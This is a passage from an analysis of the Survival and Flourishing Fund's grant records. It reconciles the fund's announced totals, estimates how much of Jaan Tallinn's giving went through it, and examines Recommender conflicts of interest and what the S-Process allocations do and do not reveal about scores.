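The 2021 figures agree if SFF rounded the total for each of its two grant rounds up to $10 million before adding them. The 2023 figures differ by the $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants that SFF included in its announcement. Without it, the rounds total $32.7 million.

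The Initiative Committee's grants explain the $17 million gap in 2024. SFF announced $19.86 million for the main round and $4.1 million for the flexHEG round, but the committee made its grants outside both. Its entries in SFF's cumulative list add up to $16.61 million, which brings the total to $40.6 million. That rounds to $41 million only if both of the identical $100,000 entries for Jacob Lagerros are included, so SFF probably counted both, whether or not one is a duplicate.

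The difference for 2022 has no good explanation. The cumulative list gives $18.2 million, which is close to the announced total and well above $16 million. Leaving out the $1.7 million in the first list of Speculation Grants would reduce the announced total to $16.4 million, but SFF has not said that it left them out.

These definitions affect the trend. SFF's application rounds, excluding Lightspeed, shrank by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, from $32.7 million to $24.0 million, while its yearly figures rose by about a quarter. The Initiative Committee, which takes no applications, more than made up the difference. An applicant who saw only the yearly figures would have thought there was more money to apply for.

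The lists also allow an estimate of how much of Tallinn's giving went through SFF, which he mostly does not report. For 2024 the estimate includes the Initiative Committee, and for 2023 it includes Lightspeed:

| Year | Tallinn's part of SFF's totals | His reported grants | Share through SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.6M | $4.3M | 84% |
| 2021 | $18.4M | $22M | 84% |
| 2022 | $18.1M | $23M | 79% |
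| 2023 | up to $40.7M | $43.2M | up to 94% |
| 2024 | $39.2M | $51M | 77% |

The 2023 figure is a maximum because other donors paid for some of the Lightspeed grants, and because the results for early 2023 do not separate Tallinn's money from that of the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

In 2024, about $12 million of Tallinn's grants seem to have gone through other channels. This figure is rough because SFF counts recommendations by round, while Tallinn counts grants by calendar year. In 2021, for example, Tallinn reported $1.9 million for four organisations that pass money on to others, but SFF's lists show $2.8 million from him for only two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. He must have counted some of that money in another year or under another heading.

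SFF's share may be lower in 2026. According to the funder information for *Lightcone Commons*, Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for its first round if other donors also gave $10 million. None of that money would appear in SFF's list.

### Which donor paid

SFF's results for early 2023 give one amount per group, although Tallinn and FLI were both Funders. Austin (2023), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, copied the table to the EA Forum with a chart that distinguished AI groups from the others. Seven months later, Vipul Naik pointed out in a comment that the table did not show which Funder had paid for what. Naik thought it was possible to work out the split by combining SFF's table, FLI's page of 2023 grants and Tallinn's list of donations.

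If SFF's table shows $300,000 for a group and FLI's page shows $100,000, Tallinn should have paid the other $200,000, which readers can check against his own list.

The check can fail even when nothing is wrong. If Tallinn's list has $350,000, he may have given the group another $150,000 outside the round. If FLI's page doesn't list the grant, it may be under the name of a fiscal sponsor. FAR AI has two entries in that round, $2,028,000 and $1,063,000, so a single payment could belong to either.

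Naik also wondered why SFF had left out the split. SFF's cumulative list now has a donor column, but it lists every entry for that round under Tallinn's name. Either FLI ended up funding none of that round, or the column is wrong for some part of the $20.1 million. The second seems more likely, since SFF probably filled in the column without checking the payments.

The column is more useful for other rounds, and readers can catch some mistakes in it by adding up the grants. One entry from late 2020, $218,000 for a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, lists "SAF" as its source. If that is a typo for SFF, SFF's own grants in that round add up to exactly $650,000, the same total as in the previous round.

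In 2026, Tallinn contributes to all 70 of the entries that Moskovitz supports, though sometimes very little. Dovetail's entry, for example, has $19,000 from Tallinn and $1,000,000 from Moskovitz. Another 45 entries have only Tallinn's money. If the two had chosen independently, Moskovitz would probably have backed at least one group that Tallinn didn't. Moskovitz's money seems to have mostly topped up groups that were already getting some of Tallinn's, but SFF's list doesn't show how the two budgets interacted.

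### Recommenders with ties to recipients

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not state a rule on conflicts of interest in its 2024 or 2025 results. It may well have kept the rule that Mowshowitz described in 2021, which barred Recommenders from funding groups with which they had a conflict of interest.

Outsiders can still put an upper limit on what a Recommender gave to a connected group. It can't be more than the Recommender's whole track gave:

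| Recipient | Recommender with a tie | Total recommended | From that Recommender's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares (Main) | $1,607,000 | $46,000 (3%) |
| Eisenstat Research Program, 2025 | Bourgon and Soares (Main) | $593,000 | $251,000 (42%) |
| Balsa Research, 2024 | Zvi Mowshowitz (Freedom) | $33,000 | $33,000 (100%) |
| Psychosecurity Ethics, 2024 | Nell Watson (Freedom) | $38,000 | $38,000 (100%) |

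Even if SFF had no rule, Bourgon and Soares could have directed at most 3 percent of the amount recommended for their employer, MIRI, though they could still have influenced colleagues in discussion.

The limit is no help with the two small grants from 2024, because the connected Recommender's own track supplied all the money.

The Eisenstat Research Program is harder to judge because it was a separate applicant, but MIRI was the receiving charity for half of its money. A rule against funding one's employer might or might not cover a grant that passes through the employer's accounts. The other four members of the Main Track could also have supplied the whole $251,000.

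SFF also doesn't explain how conflicts affect the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Suppose ten Recommenders score a group at 6 and two have to abstain. The average is 6 if the software leaves out the two, and 5 if it counts them as zeros. In the second case, the group may lose money because two of its staff are on the panel. Counting abstentions as zeros could be part of the reason MIRI received nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2025.

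Outsiders cannot check the ties of the three anonymous 2025 Recommenders. No evidence connects the one on the Freedom Track to MIRI, but the public record can't rule out a connection. Even when a Recommender is named, outsiders can look up only some ties, such as jobs, and not friendships or past collaborations.

### Why the amounts do not reveal the scores

In the worked example of the S-Process, Recommender R1 saw no value in organisation C, and the final grants were $30,000 for A, $10,000 for B and $20,000 for C. Suppose instead that R1 values C at 3 − 0.1*x*, where *x* is the amount C has received so far, in thousands of dollars.

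Nothing changes, because R1 makes the same choices as before. On R1's first three turns, A is worth 10, 8 and 6 to R1, and C is worth only 3. By R1's fourth turn, C has received $10,000 from R2 and is worth 2 to R1, while B is worth 5.

R1's starting value for C could be anything from 0 to just under 6. At 7, R1 would have given to C on the third turn, and B would have ended up with nothing. From the grants, a reader can rule out a very high score but can't tell whether R1 was indifferent to C or moderately enthusiastic. R2's score for B is even less certain. R2 gave B nothing, but could have valued the first dollar to B at almost 9, nearly as much as the first dollar to C.

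The same is true of real rounds. Let λ be the value that a Recommender puts on the last dollar they direct. On that turn, they chose the best remaining option, so no other organisation was worth more than λ to them. Afterwards, the other Recommenders may have given those organisations more money, which can only lower the value of a further dollar. So when the money runs out, the following holds for every organisation *k* that the Recommender was free to fund:

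*v*ₖ(*X*ₖ) ≤ λ

Here *X*ₖ is the total that organisation *k* received, and *v*ₖ(*X*ₖ) is the value this Recommender puts on the organisation's next dollar. In words, a further dollar to any of the organisations is worth no more to the Recommender than the last dollar the Recommender spent.

This is an inequality with unknowns on both sides. Nobody publishes λ, which differs from person to person. The inequality also doesn't show how a Recommender valued an organisation's first dollars, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether a Recommender liked a group.

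The Fairness Track, for example, allocated $0 to MIRI. Leaving aside Tallinn's final adjustments and the boost for Matching Pledges, this means that none of the three Fairness Recommenders thought a further dollar for MIRI, on top of $1,607,000, was better than the last dollar they allocated elsewhere. They may all have thought that MIRI's first $500,000 was excellent value and been glad that someone else was funding it.

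When a track gives a group money, at least one of the track's members must have preferred that group to all their other options at some point, again leaving aside Tallinn's adjustments. Outsiders don't learn which member it was or whether the others agreed.

There are also far more scores than published amounts. The 2025 panel had about 120 proposals and twelve Recommenders. If each Recommender set three values per proposal, as in the forum participant's account, they set about 4,320 values in total. Even if each had scored only 50 proposals, the total would have been 1,800. SFF's table has 88 recipients and four columns of amounts, or 352 numbers, many of them zero.

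Publishing the results for more budgets would help outsiders, but it would not let them work out every valuation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave them a few more choices to compare when it simulated two larger rounds for other donors. In the worked example, a complete set of budgets would show the order in which the organisations received money (A, A, A, C, B, C), but that order is the same whether R1 values C's first dollar at 0 or at 5.9.

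### Refusals, reasons and results

An outsider cannot tell from each cause's share of the money whether SFF's panels favour AI, because SFF does not publish who applied and was turned down, whether by the panel or by the Speculators. Suppose 90 out of 100 applicants work on AI, all 100 ask for similar sums, and the panel funds 60 percent of the AI groups and 60 percent of the others. AI then gets about 90 percent of the money, although the panel had no preference for it.

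Outsiders may also now have fewer published reasons to draw on. Mowshowitz's guide for donors covered 2024 and 2025, but he writes in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) that he has not had time to renew it this season. Instead, he offers some top picks and describes how he sees the field.

A fundraising letter from Balsa in the same post is about the closest thing in the record to a report on what happened after a grant. Jennifer Chen writes that Balsa was mostly a one-person operation until May 2026, when it hired a full-time maritime policy analyst, and that its research output has grown significantly since. Balsa hopes to raise $650,000, so the letter is not a neutral assessment. It also can't show much about the effect of SFF's $33,000 grant from 2024, because Balsa got the money to expand in late 2025 and SFF's list has no later grants to it.

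Repeat funding is another possible sign of how a group has done, since a new panel can look at its earlier work. The Topos Institute received a recommendation in eight consecutive main rounds, from late 2021 to 2026, so several panels must have included someone who thought well of it. But the panels were not fully independent, since Mowshowitz, who was excited about Topos in 2021, served on at least three of them. The amounts also ranged from $4,000 to $653,000, and the differences do not necessarily reflect the quality of its work.

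SFF has funded at least one project about a former recipient. In 2020, Tallinn gave $80,000 to Leverage Research through an SFF round. The 2026 list includes $46,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz for a project called "The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0".
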